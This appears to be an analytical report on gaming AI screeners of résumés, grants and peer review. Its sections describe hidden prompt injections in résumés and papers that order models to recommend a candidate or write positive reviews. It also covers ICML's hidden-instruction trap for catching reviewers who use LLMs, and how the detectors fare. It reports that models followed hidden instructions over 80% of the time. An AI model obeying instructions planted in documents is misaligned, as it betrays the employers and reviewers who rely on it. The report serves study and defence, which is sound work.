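Nimase and colleagues also asked a language model whether each product description contained material meant to influence a ranking system rather than inform a buyer. They set the detector to flag 6% of the original descriptions. The last two columns show the average gain in a list of ten.

| Type of rewriting | Share flagged | Places gained without the detector | Places gained with it |
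|---|---|---|---|
| More authoritative tone | 10% | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Added summary for AI readers | 18% | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| General rewrite | 31% | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Added quotations | 76% | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Added statistics | 74% | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The detector caught most of the descriptions with added quotations or statistics but usually missed those rewritten in a more authoritative tone. Adding a filter for promotional words removed nearly all the gain from the general rewrite and about half the gain from the authoritative tone. Together, the detector and filter also flagged 10% of the original descriptions.

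Suppose 200 of 1,000 applicants had a chatbot make their résumés sound more authoritative. A detector that performed as in the table would flag 20 of those 200 and 48 of the other 800, so most of the flagged applicants would not have used a chatbot this way. False alarms could be far more common in practice, because a threshold that flagged 5% of the originals in four of the study's collections flagged 43% in the fifth.

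### Where legitimate editing ends

Even a perfect detector would not settle which uses of AI to forbid. Thorne and colleagues note that British research funding policy allows applicants to use AI for structuring and language editing but prohibits reviewers from using it. A rule against all machine rewriting would also hurt applicants who write in a second language.

Martinez suggests four conditions for legitimate optimization. The facts and their qualifications must remain true, and any statistics, reviews and references must be genuine. The text must inform readers and contain no hidden commands to a model. It must disclose commercial interests and treat competitors fairly.

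Some of Yang and colleagues' strategies would break the first condition. One removes words such as "preliminary" and "exploratory", and another deletes admissions that the experiments were insufficient. Readers need to know if a result is preliminary. Yang and colleagues describe all their edits as normal academic writing, which may be an accurate description of what authors do but is too lenient a standard for what they should do.

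Other edits, such as the clerk's line about stakeholder management, meet all four conditions without informing the reader. Yang and colleagues argue that checking the text alone can't separate clarification from manipulation, because the difference depends on whether the framing fits the evidence. For example, the same sentence saying that a paper is the first to address a problem can be helpful or misleading, depending on whether it is true.

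### Checking the evidence before the prose

If a gatekeeper can't reliably detect reframing, it can give the framing less influence. Yang and colleagues recommend scoring the methods, experiments and results first, and judging the writing separately. Their rewriting system couldn't change the data, tables or equations, so a score based only on those parts would have been the same before and after rewriting. Nobody has tested how well a model would judge a paper from those parts alone, and some papers would be hard to understand without the text explaining the numbers.

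Thorne and colleagues' results suggest that reading a proposal in parts helps. When the model reviewed groups of related sections separately, the average detection score rose from 0.17 to 0.29, and for unclear writing it rose from about 0.01 to 0.15. Its scores were also more consistent from one run to the next. Having five AI reviewers with different personalities rank one another's reviews took more computation but did no better than a single reading.

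An employer could ask for specific facts instead of a polished description. The question "Which software did you use for the reports, and how many shops did they cover?" would prompt the clerk to mention Excel and the 14 shops, and would leave little room for phrases like "stakeholder management". The clerk could still lie, but the employer would have something definite to check.

Yang and colleagues also recommend testing AI reviewers with presentation-only changes before using them. An employer could take a few hundred old résumés, have a chatbot rewrite them without adding facts, and compare the scores. If rewriting changed a résumé's score by about as much as the usual gap between people the employer interviewed and people it rejected, the model would be too sensitive to presentation. The test would need several rounds of feedback, because with Claude Sonnet 4 a single rewrite produced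 only about a fifth of the gain from rehearsal.

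## Manipulation found in real résumés and research papers

Experiments show how a trick can affect a model, but not how many people use it. Hidden text is the easiest kind of gaming to count, because the file contains text that the page doesn't show. Researchers and companies have counted it in résumés, where most of it was an old trick. They have also found some in research papers. Conference organizers have also used hidden text to catch reviewers who broke a rule against using language models.

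### Nearly 200,000 résumés

*Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, by Mohan Zhang and colleagues, is a study of 196,682 résumés from hireEZ, a recruiting software company that took part in the research. Of these, 83,277 came from a system that matches candidates with jobs and dated from July 2024 to November 2025. The other 113,405 came from employers' applicant tracking systems and went back to July 2019.

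The researchers built two detectors. One starts with fixed rules that flag tiny type, text close to the colour of its background, and text that barely shows when software renders the page. About 2% of résumés contain such text. A language model then reads only the flagged passages and classifies each as an attempt to influence screening or an accident, such as part of a watermark left over from converting a file.

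The other detector gives a model pictures of the pages along with the extracted text, and asks it what appears only in the text. It costs 1.3 cents and takes 25 seconds per résumé, compared with 0.01 cents and just over a second for the rule-based detector. Checking the whole collection this way would have cost $2,680 instead of $20, so the researchers used the rule-based detector for the full count.

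They first ran both detectors on 62,029 résumés from the matching system and checked some of the results by hand:

| Flagged by | Résumés | Checked by hand | Confirmed as attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Rule-based detector only | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Picture comparison only | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

From these checks, Zhang and colleagues estimated that 86.1% of the rule-based detector's flags and 92.7% of the picture comparison's flags were correct. The rule-based detector flagged 2,030 résumés, or about 1% of the full collection. The rate was 1.19% in the matching system and 0.91% in the tracking systems.

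The researchers' own checks don't quite support their claim that the estimate is a conservative lower bound. About one flag in seven was a false alarm, and these outnumber the few cases that only the picture comparison caught, so correcting for both would lower the estimate to about 0.9%. The detectors could also have missed many cases. The researchers found no hidden attempts in 100 unflagged résumés, but at the 95% confidence level, up to 3% of unflagged résumés could still contain them, which would be more than twice as many as the detectors found.

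A hidden passage also doesn't prove that the applicant put it there. *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*, a Duke University article (Kingery, 2026), reports that the team did not assume bad intent, because some applicants may have used templates that already contained hidden text.

### Keyword stuffing in white type

Most of the hidden text was data injection, which adds content to a résumé without giving the model instructions. It accounted for 90.5% of the flagged résumés from the matching system and 95.7% of those from the tracking systems. Lists of skills were the most common form, and others included work experience, certificates and requirements copied word for word from a job advertisement. Applicants were already hiding such text in 2019, before employers commonly used language models to screen résumés, so most of what the study calls prompt injection is hidden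 keyword stuffing.

Only about 140 of the 196,682 résumés, or one in 1,400, contained an order to the model. About 60% of these orders combined several techniques, such as telling the model to ignore its instructions and then to recommend the applicant. About 28% were simple commands, such as "Hire Me". Kingery describes all of the flagged résumés as containing hidden instructions, which is wrong for more than nine in ten of them.

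The researchers didn't check whether the hidden skills and experience were true, and hiding them counts as data injection either way. Some applicants may have listed software they had never used, while others may have hidden a list of skills they really had because it would have cluttered the page.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that applicants prefer data injection because it works more reliably when software sorts a résumé into fields. They offer this only as a possible explanation, though Barach cites it as a finding. Habit is a simpler explanation, since careers advice has recommended adding keywords for years.

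The researchers found no machine-optimized strings of text, which some methods in the product-ranking experiments built using a model's internals. Applicants rarely have access to the internals of an employer's model. But the researchers could have missed such strings, because the model that checks suspicious passages might misclassify a meaningless string as damage from file conversion.

Ordinary security tools work poorly on résumés because most of the manipulation is data injection, such as a hidden list of programming languages, which looks the same as a visible list in plain text. Zhang and colleagues tested three existing detectors on 10,000 résumés, 100 of which contained confirmed hidden text. PromptGuard found five of the 100 and PromptArmor found seven, since both look mainly for instructions. DataSentinel found 87, but it flagged more than 90% of all the résumés.

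### A rise in 2024, then a decline

In the tracking systems, the share of résumés with hidden manipulation attempts stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from late 2019 to late 2023, a period that included more than three years before ChatGPT came out. The share jumped to about 1.2% in 2024, then returned to its earlier range in the second half of 2025, at 0.67%. In the matching system, it also fell, from around 1.5% in mid-2024 to about 1.0% in late 2025.

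The study's abstract mentions only that hidden attempts have become noticeably more common over the past one to two years, but the body also reports the decline. Neil Gong, one of the researchers, told Kingery that the team was surprised by "how quickly the tactic is spreading", and the Duke article says the numbers rose sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025.

If the share of résumés with hidden text fell from 1.5% to 1.0% while their estimated number rose sevenfold, the matching system must have been handling about ten times as many résumés by the end. The rise therefore comes from the growth in total résumés. Employers still have more résumés with hidden text to deal with, even though the average applicant had become less likely to hide it.

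Zhang and colleagues suggest that publicity about prompt injection caused the rise in 2024, and that applicants later became more cautious as employers learned about the trick. They tested neither explanation. The mix of employers and job boards that supplied the tracking systems may also have changed, which could have affected the rate even if applicants behaved the same way.

Differences between groups of applicants were mostly small. People with master's degrees were flagged slightly more often than those with bachelor's degrees. People with doctorates were flagged at about half the average rate, but that figure is based on just 12 flagged résumés across the two collections. Technology workers had the most flagged résumés, mainly because so many applicants worked in technology.

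### What happened to the applicants

The study did not measure whether hidden text helped anyone. The résumé data did not include hiring decisions, and the researchers chose not to test planted text on working systems, to avoid harming applicants. Gong told Kingery that such tricks would have been "completely effective" a few years ago, but the study contains no evidence for this. In experiments, some older models largely ignored planted praise.

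Reports of results in real hiring are anecdotal. The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it*, a reprint of a 2025 New York Times article, describes a graduate who got one interview from about 60 applications. After adding hidden instructions, she got six from about 30, and one employer hired her. Luck alone would rarely produce such a difference. But she sent the two sets of applications at different times, and a journalist is more likely to hear about a dramatic success than about an attempt that changed nothing.

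Other applicants in the article did worse. One consultant got five interviews within days of adding hidden text, but a recruiter who discovered it rejected him. A recruiter found a British applicant's hidden instruction after turning all the text black, and the applicant didn't get the job. A recruiter in North Carolina said she found hidden text almost every week and rejected anyone who used it.

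### Why other figures are higher

The Star also gives figures from two companies that process many applications. ManpowerGroup, a staffing firm, finds hidden text in about 100,000 résumés a year. Greenhouse, which runs a hiring platform, estimates how many résumés contain a trick. Greenhouse also reports a survey of job seekers and hiring managers in *An AI Trust Crisis* (2025).

| Source | What it counted | Share |
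|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Résumés with hidden text apparently meant to influence screening | 1% |
| Greenhouse's platform | Résumés containing a trick, first half of 2025 | 1% |
| ManpowerGroup | Résumés with any hidden text, among those it scans with AI | 10% |
| Greenhouse's survey | US hiring managers who said they had caught hidden prompts | 22% |
| Greenhouse's survey | US job seekers who said they had used hidden text | 41% |

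ManpowerGroup's figure should be higher than the others because it covers any hidden text, including text hidden by accident. But this doesn't explain the whole gap, since the rules in Zhang and colleagues' detector also picked up accidents and flagged only about 2% of résumés. ManpowerGroup may look in more places, since it found one applicant's instructions inside the file data of a photograph. Harmless formatting may also trigger its software more easily, or its applicants may be different. The company has published too little about its method to tell.

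The survey figure of 41% is a share of job seekers, so it includes anyone who hid text once and then sent 50 ordinary applications. If all the job seekers sent the same number of applications, those who admitted to the trick would have to use it in about one application in 40 to produce a rate of 1%. That is possible, but it seems too rare for people who believe the trick works. Some respondents probably read the question loosely and counted visible keywords or help from a chatbot.

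Fortune (2025) repeated the 41% figure, which has become the best-known number on the subject. Greenhouse benefits from alarming figures because it sells products meant to restore trust in hiring. Its estimate from its own platform is far lower and agrees with Zhang and colleagues' count, so 1% is the best available figure for the share of résumés with a deliberate hidden attempt at manipulation.

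The hiring managers' answers fit quite well with 1% of applications containing hidden text. At that rate, someone who received 100 applications would have a 63% chance of getting at least one, though most managers would never notice the text.

### Hidden orders in research papers

In July 2025 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported finding hidden instructions to AI reviewers in more than a dozen unpublished papers, mostly in computer science. According to heise online's *Give only positive reviews*, the authors used white or tiny type to hide them, and some defended the practice.

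In *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, Lin (2026) searched for similar phrases and found 18 papers on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before publication. Ten told the model to write a positive review, three told it to recommend acceptance and two did both. The other three contained a detailed outline of the strengths to praise and the trivial weaknesses to mention. Many authors probably copied the text from one another, since seven of the 18 papers used identical wording.

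Lin found no hidden instructions on four other preprint sites or in published papers, but the true number of papers containing them was probably higher than 18. A search for known phrases misses instructions worded differently. Authors could also submit a paper with a hidden instruction and remove it before posting the paper publicly. Outsiders can't check for this in most cases because most submissions to conferences and journals are confidential. Nobody can calculate a rate from these 18 papers, as they can from the résumé count.

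Later discoveries support Lin's suspicion. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) describes a hidden instruction in a paper in *Computer Methods in Biomechanics and Biomedical Engineering*. The publisher has since retracted the paper. The article also describes an instruction that appeared in a preprint but not in the journal version. Nick Brown, who investigates errors and misconduct in research, found it by searching the file for the word "ignore". It was in a figure, in tiny type the same colour as the graph.

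Some authors said they had planted the instructions to catch reviewers who used AI against the rules. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Could AI Help Fix Peer Review* (2026) accepts this defence and compares the instructions to a sting operation that affects only reviewers who aren't doing their job. Lin rejects the defence because all the instructions favoured the author, whereas a real trap would use a neutral instruction or one that made the review obviously wrong.

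Lin's argument is stronger. A trap has to produce a sign that the person who set it can recognize. An instruction to be positive doesn't, because an author who receives a favourable review can't tell whether a person or a chatbot wrote it.

### How organizers caught reviewers

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) set a trap of this kind in 2026, when it was reviewing more than 24,000 papers. It had two policies for reviewers. One prohibited any use of language models, and the other allowed reviewers to use them to understand a paper and polish their writing. The strict policy applied only to reviewers who had chosen it or said that either was acceptable.

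The organizers describe the trap in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026). They compiled a list of 170,000 phrases, picked two at random for each paper, and hid an instruction in the PDF that told a language model to include both in its review. A reviewer who uploaded the file to a chatbot and pasted the answer into the review form would submit the two phrases without knowing their significance.

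The trap caught 795 reviews by 506 people under the strict policy, who had agreed not to use language models. That was about 1% of all reviews, so the share under the strict policy must have been higher. The organizers deleted the flagged reviews. Of the 506 people, 51 had used a language model in more than half of their reviews. The organizers deleted all of their reviews and removed them from the conference's reviewer pool.

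The organizers also rejected 497 papers without further review. ICML requires each paper to name a qualified reviewer who takes part in the reviewing, and misconduct by that person can get the paper rejected. The 497 papers had named 398 of the people caught as their reviewers. The other 108 people caught were not the named reviewer for any paper still under review.

### Why false accusations were unlikely

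The method comes from *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025). Software that judges whether a text sounds like AI may repeatedly accuse the same person wrongly, because some people naturally write that way. Rao and colleagues avoid this by choosing the phrases at random, so a person's writing style doesn't make them more likely to use the ones assigned to a particular paper.

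Suppose an honest review happens to contain ten of the 170,000 phrases. The chance that both of the assigned phrases are among them is

10/170,000 × 9/169,999 ≈ 1 in 320 million

Across 30,000 such reviews, the chance of even one false match would be about 1 in 10,000, the same probability the organizers calculated for wrongly flagging any review under the strict policy. The organizers also read each flagged review, in case an honest reviewer had noticed the hidden instruction and quoted it as a warning.

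The calculation addresses only the chance of a coincidence, so it shows that a language model almost certainly processed the paper, but not what the reviewer used the model for. Agarwal and colleagues say they were not judging the quality of the reviews or anyone's intentions.

NeurIPS, another large AI conference, checked authors in its 2026 position paper track with a detector that judges the text itself. NeurIPS (2026) announced that it would reject 178 submissions, or 18.4%, and ask for evidence of substantial human work on another 123. The organizers say they ran several analyses to rule out large numbers of false alarms. A check on authors can't use planted phrases, because authors would have to plant them in their own papers. It has to rely on style or other evidence, so its errors can't be limited by choosing phrases at random.

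### How many reviewers the trap missed

In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most leading models followed ICML's hidden instructions more than 80% of the time. Rao and colleagues had reported that older models followed their best method's instruction, to begin the review with a made-up citation, 98.6% of the time. More than 94% of the marked reviews kept their mark after another model paraphrased them. The method also worked in up to 89% of reviews of grant proposals.

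The 98.6% figure measures only how often a model inserted a harmless phrase, though Lin cites it as evidence that hidden instructions can manipulate reviews. Changing a model's verdict is a different task, and the experiments on scores had much more varied results.

If models followed the instruction in 80% of cases, the 795 flagged reviews would imply that only about 200 more escaped because a model did not follow it. An anonymous survey suggests that many more went undetected. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports that 22.5% of respondents under the strict policy said they had used a language model. The 506 people caught would be 22.5% of those under the policy only if it covered about 2,250 of the conference's 17,000 reviewers.

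Fewer than one in ten reviewers answered the survey (1,486 responses), and those who did may not have been typical. Even so, people might admit to many uses that the trap could not have caught. A reviewer might have asked a chatbot to explain one equation, or written a draft by hand and pasted only that into a chatbot to improve the wording. Neither would normally put the hidden phrases into the review.

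The organizers acknowledge that their method was easy to get around, especially since people knew about it for almost the whole review period. A reviewer could remove the instruction or edit out the phrases. The organizers expected to catch only the most careless cases, in which someone gave the file to a model and copied the answer. The 1% therefore depends on how careless reviewers were as well as how many broke the rules, much as a count of hidden text in résumés includes only the applicants who left traces.

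The conference also assigned some reviewers and papers to the two policies at random. Dudík found almost no difference between the two groups in scores, reviewers' confidence or final decisions. This doesn't show that language models have no effect on reviews, because many people under the strict policy used them anyway, and 36.5% of respondents under the permissive policy admitted to uses that it prohibited.

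### Honest reviewers find the trap

NeurIPS also hid instructions in papers in 2026 to catch AI-written peer reviews. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that some reviewers found the hidden text without using a chatbot. Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, sometimes converts papers to Word documents, which can make hidden text visible. He assumed that a paper's authors had hidden the instruction and initially rejected the paper. He changed his mind after finding hidden text in a second paper and reading online that the conference had planted it.

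Other reviewers may have rejected papers for the same reason without discovering their mistake. The organizers told reviewers who contacted them not to penalize the authors, but didn't tell those who never asked. After the publicity of 2025, a reviewer who found a hidden instruction had good reason to suspect the author. Conferences that use such traps could prevent these mistakes by telling reviewers in advance that some hidden text comes from the organizers, although the warning would also help people evade the traps.

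Auer also argued that treating reviewers as suspects damages the trust that peer review depends on. Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, called the traps a poor mechanism that would not solve the larger problems of peer review. Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML and helped develop the method, told The Transmitter that researchers had overwhelmingly supported it because they were tired of reviewers who pasted in AI text without making any effort.

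The protection against false accusations also depends on which phrases the organizers planted and how they chose them. The Transmitter gives "The claims of the paper" as an example of a phrase that NeurIPS planted, and an honest reviewer could easily write that. Finding it in a review would be weak evidence alone, but finding several planted phrases would be much stronger evidence if the organizers had drawn them at random from a long list. The organizers declined to discuss the details because doing so would make the trap less effective.

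### What the counts leave out

All the searches for manipulation in résumés and papers look for something the writer tried to hide. They miss false job titles in ordinary black type, visible sentences meant for a model, and especially visible rewriting. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (Gal, 2026) reports that rewording only a paper's abstract can raise its AI review scores for about a dollar, and that the rewording is hard to distinguish from normal editing.

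Rewriting is probably far more common than hidden text, because it is easy, looks respectable and often improves the document for human readers too. But searching files can't show how much of it is intended to game the screening. In *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 230 publications and official records and warned against treating a demonstration that a trick works as evidence that many people use it.

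Wang and colleagues also found little direct evidence of how people adapt after an institution introduces a new control. This makes the decline in hidden text during 2025 hard to interpret. Some applicants may have stopped trying to game the software, while others may have stopped hiding keywords because a chatbot could work them into visible sentences. Detectors would record a decline in either case.

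## Application volumes and the value of written applications

A chatbot that can work keywords into visible sentences can also write the rest of an application. People can therefore apply for more jobs and grants in the same time, so gatekeepers have more to read even if no applicant tries to mislead them. Good writing also becomes weaker evidence of an applicant's effort or ability.

### The rise in grant applications

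Geraint Rees of University College London and James Wilsdon of the Research on Research Institute (RoRI) collected application numbers from 12 research funders in six countries. According to RoRI's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?*, applications rose 17% between 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and 2024. By 2025 they were 57% above the 2022 level, so they grew by about a third from 2024 to 2025. The increase ranged from 14% for British Academy postdoctoral fellowships to 142% for the European Union's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships. If applications to a funder rose 57% and the number of awards stayed the same, a 20% success rate would fall to about 13%.

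Wilsdon thinks AI probably caused a significant part of the increase, which began soon after ChatGPT's launch. But Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026) reports that when Rees and Wilsdon published the figures in Nature, they wrote that it was "not yet possible to pinpoint" whether or how AI use had affected the number and quality of applications.

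British figures are a reason for caution. Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI* reports that applications to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder, rose by more than 80% in seven years, a period that began well before ChatGPT. The number of grants awarded halved over the same period. Together, these changes would reduce a success rate of 30% to about 8%.

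Fewer awards can lead to more applications even if no one uses AI. A researcher needs three attempts on average to win a grant when the chance of success is one in three, and ten when it is one in ten. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, made fewer new awards in the 2025 fiscal year, probably in part because it paid for more of them in advance. NIH (2026) reports that applications kept growing that year.

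AI probably adds to this pressure by making each extra application less work. In Future Campus' *Research Grant System Teeters on the Cusp of an AI Hellscape* (2026), a researcher describes having AI write a proposal with the title and aim of one of their own rejected applications. The first draft needed only about 20 more prompts, and the researcher thought it could win funding with a little polishing. This is one person's opinion of one draft, but someone who can produce a proposal this easily has little reason to write only one.

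Applications also score better than they used to. Times Higher Education reports that 5% of applications fell below the quality threshold for further consideration in 2025, compared with 20% in 2018. Some of the improvement may have come before ChatGPT, but reviewers now have to choose among many more proposals that look good. RoRI's *AI agents pose existential threat to research funding* describes a seminar in June 2026 at which Rees and Wilsdon argued that AI improves the weakest proposals but not the best ones, which makes excellent ideas harder to distinguish from average ones.

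### AI use and success in US grants

Researchers can estimate how many applicants use AI by looking for words that language models overuse. Naser (2026), in *LLM Signals in Funded Grants*, counted how often 68 such words and phrases appeared in 221,425 summaries of funded projects. After ChatGPT's release, they became 52% more common at the US National Science Foundation (NSF), 27% at the US National Institutes of Health and 54% at UK Research and Innovation. In a 300-word NSF summary, that is an increase from about 0.8 of these words to 1.3, far too small to show whether a particular applicant used AI.

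The words have recently become less common at NSF and UKRI, though not at NIH. Naser warns that this doesn't necessarily mean fewer people are using AI. Newer models may overuse different words, and applicants may delete the ones they know look suspicious.

In *The Rise of Large Language Models*, Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied about 1,600 proposals to NSF and 4,100 to NIH from two large US universities, including unsuccessful proposals, which are normally confidential. They also studied the public summaries of about 131,000 awards. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite summaries of grants that started in 2021, before ChatGPT, and compared the words in the two versions. This let them estimate what share of the sentences in a newer summary a model had written or changed. The share was near zero in many summaries and around 10% to 15% in many others.

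They then measured how much each summary differed in subject from those the same agency had funded the year before. Projects for which a researcher used more AI were more like recently funded work than the same researcher's other projects. At NSF, awards with high AI use (the 75th percentile) ranked about five places out of 100 lower in distinctiveness than awards with low use (the 25th percentile). At NIH, they ranked about four places lower.

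The projects themselves seem to have become more conventional. AI makes texts sound alike, but when Qian and colleagues had a model rewrite old summaries without changing the science, the summaries' distinctiveness hardly changed. AI may not be the reason for the more conventional projects, though. Researchers might write daring proposals by hand and use a chatbot for safe ones, which would produce the same pattern.

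NIH proposals with high AI use had a success rate about four percentage points higher than those with low use, even when the same researcher wrote both. If one in five proposals normally won funding, that would be an increase of about a fifth. NSF proposals showed no clear difference. In Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants*, Qian speculates that NIH reviewers may prefer safe projects that yield several papers, and that AI helps proposals fit this pattern. As far as Qian knows, both agencies rely on human reviewers.

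If AI did cause the higher success rate, human experts also reward the changes it makes to a proposal. That would not prove that AI had fooled them. NIH awards with high AI use produced about 5% more papers than those with low use, though not more highly cited ones. These figures cover only the first year or two of each grant, so we can't tell from them whether the agency missed more original work.

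### More applicants for each job

Job applications have increased too. LinkedIn reported a 45% rise in a single year in 2025, according to a news report that Cui and colleagues cite. The figure alone isn't enough to tell whether AI is responsible, as many people believe. The freelance job site Freelancer.com offers better evidence because it records what both applicants and employers do.

Galdin and Silbert studied 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs on the site between January 2021 and July 2024. They had a language model rate each proposal on nine criteria, such as whether the worker had clearly read the job post. A proposal nearly identical to another by the same worker got no credit for tailoring.

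| | Before ChatGPT | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of applications per job | 29 | 63 |
| Applications the employer probably considered | 12 | 17 |
| Average time spent on an application | 1.5 minutes | 1.1 minutes |
| Value of a better proposal | $26 | $15 |

The last row compares proposals whose ratings are one standard deviation apart. Before ChatGPT, the higher-rated proposal improved a worker's chances as much as cutting the price by $26. The later figures for time and value come from March 2024 onwards.

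Employers had good reason to value these proposals. Workers who spent longer on a proposal generally tailored it better and, if hired, were more likely to complete the job successfully. After ChatGPT's release, the quality of a proposal no longer predicted whether the worker would do so. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, those that took less time even got higher ratings.

AI may not explain the whole increase in applications. Workers used the site's AI tool for 14% of later applications, or about nine per job, but total applications rose by 34 per job. Other chatbots may account for some of the rest, but the site couldn't detect their use. The share of applications from people who had never won a job on the site also rose, from 13% to 21%.

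### When a cover letter takes one click

The launch of that tool in April 2023 is a better test of cause and effect, because only workers with certain paid memberships could use it. Cui and colleagues examined 5.8 million applications for web development and internet marketing jobs over eight months. They measured tailoring by how many important words a letter shared with the job post, and compared how much tailoring changed for workers with and without access.

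Access raised tailoring by 0.16 standard deviations on average. Many workers with access rarely used the tool, and the estimated effect of using it was 1.31 standard deviations. People who had written poorly tailored letters gained the most. A worker one standard deviation above average gained about half as much as the average worker.

The benefit to workers was less certain. Access to the tool seemed to raise their chance of a callback (a private message from the employer) by about 5%, but this estimate depended on assumptions about how the two groups would otherwise have changed. The link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for letters written without it. Some of the letters written without it may have come from other chatbots, but workers who tailored letters by hand probably also got less credit for it than before.

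Employers who had hired on the site before adjusted more than those who hadn't. The link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by about half for the experienced employers and by just over a quarter for the others. The link between callbacks and workers' reputation scores became 22% stronger.

Cui and colleagues point out that relying on reputation instead of written proposals may favour established workers over newcomers. Galdin and Silbert estimate that visible characteristics such as reputation explained only about 3% of the differences in ability that proposals had revealed. If that is right, able newcomers lose their best way to stand out, and employers lose most of what proposals told them about ability.

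### An experiment in which better writing helped

An earlier experiment on another online job site had a more encouraging result. *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton, 2023) studied 480,948 people who joined the site in June and July 2021. A random half had help from software as they wrote their profiles, which served as résumés. The software suggested changes to spelling, grammar and wording but couldn't write a profile for them.

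Profiles in the group with assistance had 5% fewer errors. The weakest writers improved most, and people from countries where English is not the main language improved more than those from English-speaking countries. In the first month, 3.3% of the people with assistance found work, compared with 3.1% of the others, a relative increase of 8%. Those hired from the group with assistance also earned 10% more per hour, apparently because employers hired different people.

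Employers were no less satisfied with the workers who had received help with their writing. If good writing had been a sign of ability, this help should have led to disappointing hires by making bad writers harder to tell from good ones. Wiles and colleagues therefore argue that better writing made it easier for employers to see what people could do. On this view, the experiment helped able people who wrote badly. The satisfaction comparison is less precise than the large sample suggests, because only about 3,000 people in each group found work.

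The results differ from those on Freelancer.com partly because the tools did different things. Correcting a garbled line about Excel helps an employer understand what the clerk has done. A tailored cover letter was a useful signal because it took effort to write, and a tool that writes one in a click removes that effort. Employers on Freelancer.com had also put little value on general qualities such as clear English, so the two markets may differ in what employers look for.

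The studies also differ in scope. Wiles and colleagues compared new users with and without help in a market where most of their competitors had none, so the results show what one applicant can gain but not what happens when everyone has the same help. The Freelancer.com studies covered a whole market in which AI was spreading.

The two Freelancer.com studies differ on wages. Wages fell in Galdin and Silbert's simulation, but Cui and colleagues found no change in pay or in total hiring. However, they observed only the first five months of a tool that workers used for 17% of letters. A larger effect could appear as more people use AI, but nobody has measured one yet.

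A language model that helps write applications can be fair to some applicants and unfair to others, because writing well and working well are different abilities. A skilled programmer with poor English benefits, but one who used to study each job post carefully loses an advantage over people who haven't read it.

### Essays that sound alike

University applicants also differ in how much help they can afford. Lee, Borchers and colleagues (2026), in *The Digital Divide in Generative AI*, analysed 81,663 applications to a selective US university from the 2019–20 to 2023–24 admissions years. They counted applicants who received a fee waiver for financial need as lower-income.

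Essays by the two income groups became more alike in features such as word length and variety of vocabulary, as did essays by successful and rejected applicants. By 2024 most of the differences had disappeared, so these features could no longer help to distinguish the applicants. The trend began before ChatGPT was released and sped up afterwards, but the data include only one admissions year in which chatbots were common.

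Lee and colleagues estimated AI use by comparing essays with older ones and with ones GPT-4o wrote. The average estimate in 2024 was 10.2% for lower-income applicants and 8.0% for the rest. These figures are too high, because the same method gave 3% to 5% in years when hardly anyone could have used a chatbot, but the difference between the groups is more informative. About 40% of each group showed no sign of AI, but 22.7% of lower-income applicants were heavy users, compared with 18.7% of the others. Lower-income applicants may be using free chatbots in place of the tutors and essay coaches that richer families pay for.

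Heavier AI use was associated with worse results, even among applicants with similar grades and test scores. At the level where heavy use began, the odds of success (including a place on the waiting list) were 22% lower for lower-income applicants and 11% lower for the others than for similar applicants who showed no sign of AI use. Applied to each group's average success rate, these differences would lower the chance of success from 12.3% to 9.8% for a lower-income applicant and from 26.3% to 24.0% for another applicant.

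The study can't show that admissions staff penalized AI use, because applicants who relied heavily on a chatbot may have had less time or less to write about. The overall gap in success rates between the income groups also widened, from 10.7 to 14.0 percentage points, but changes in test requirements and a Supreme Court ruling on the use of race in admissions may have contributed.

The scholarship provider Scholarships360 doesn't base its decisions on AI detectors, which can wrongly flag people who write in a second language. But its representative Geiger says in The Hechinger Report's *Students try using AI to write scholarship essays with little luck* that many students with flagged essays didn't win anyway, because an essay that sounds like AI is "probably going to be missing the mark".

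AI use was thus associated with more success at NIH, less at this university and no clear difference at NSF. One possible reason is that grant reviewers want a clear and feasible plan, which may look much like earlier plans, while admissions readers want to learn about a particular person. Sounding like everyone else would therefore hurt an applicant more in admissions.

### Limits on applying

The simplest response to too many applications is to limit how many each person can send. Since September 2025, NIH has accepted no more than six a year from each principal investigator, the researcher who leads a project. NIH (2025) says there is evidence that AI tools had let investigators submit more than 40 applications in one round.

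NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025) reports that only 1.3% of applicants submitted more than six applications in 2024. Suppose that 13 of 1,000 applicants sent ten applications each and the other 987 sent two each. A cap of six would remove 52 of the 2,104 applications, or 2.5%. It would prevent extreme cases but do little about ordinary applicants who each apply a bit more often. NIH's figures for fiscal year 2025 can't show whether the cap works, because the year ended a few days after the cap took effect.

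Researchers can also partly get around the cap, because only applications they formally lead count towards it. A team could put a different member's name on each proposal, which favours large laboratories. NIH's *What We Heard From You Regarding the Proposed Cap* (2026) reports a similar concern about a separate plan to limit how many grants one researcher can hold. The cap on applications could be hardest on people whose salaries depend on grants. According to advice from UC Davis, they may need to apply more often when agencies fund fewer projects.

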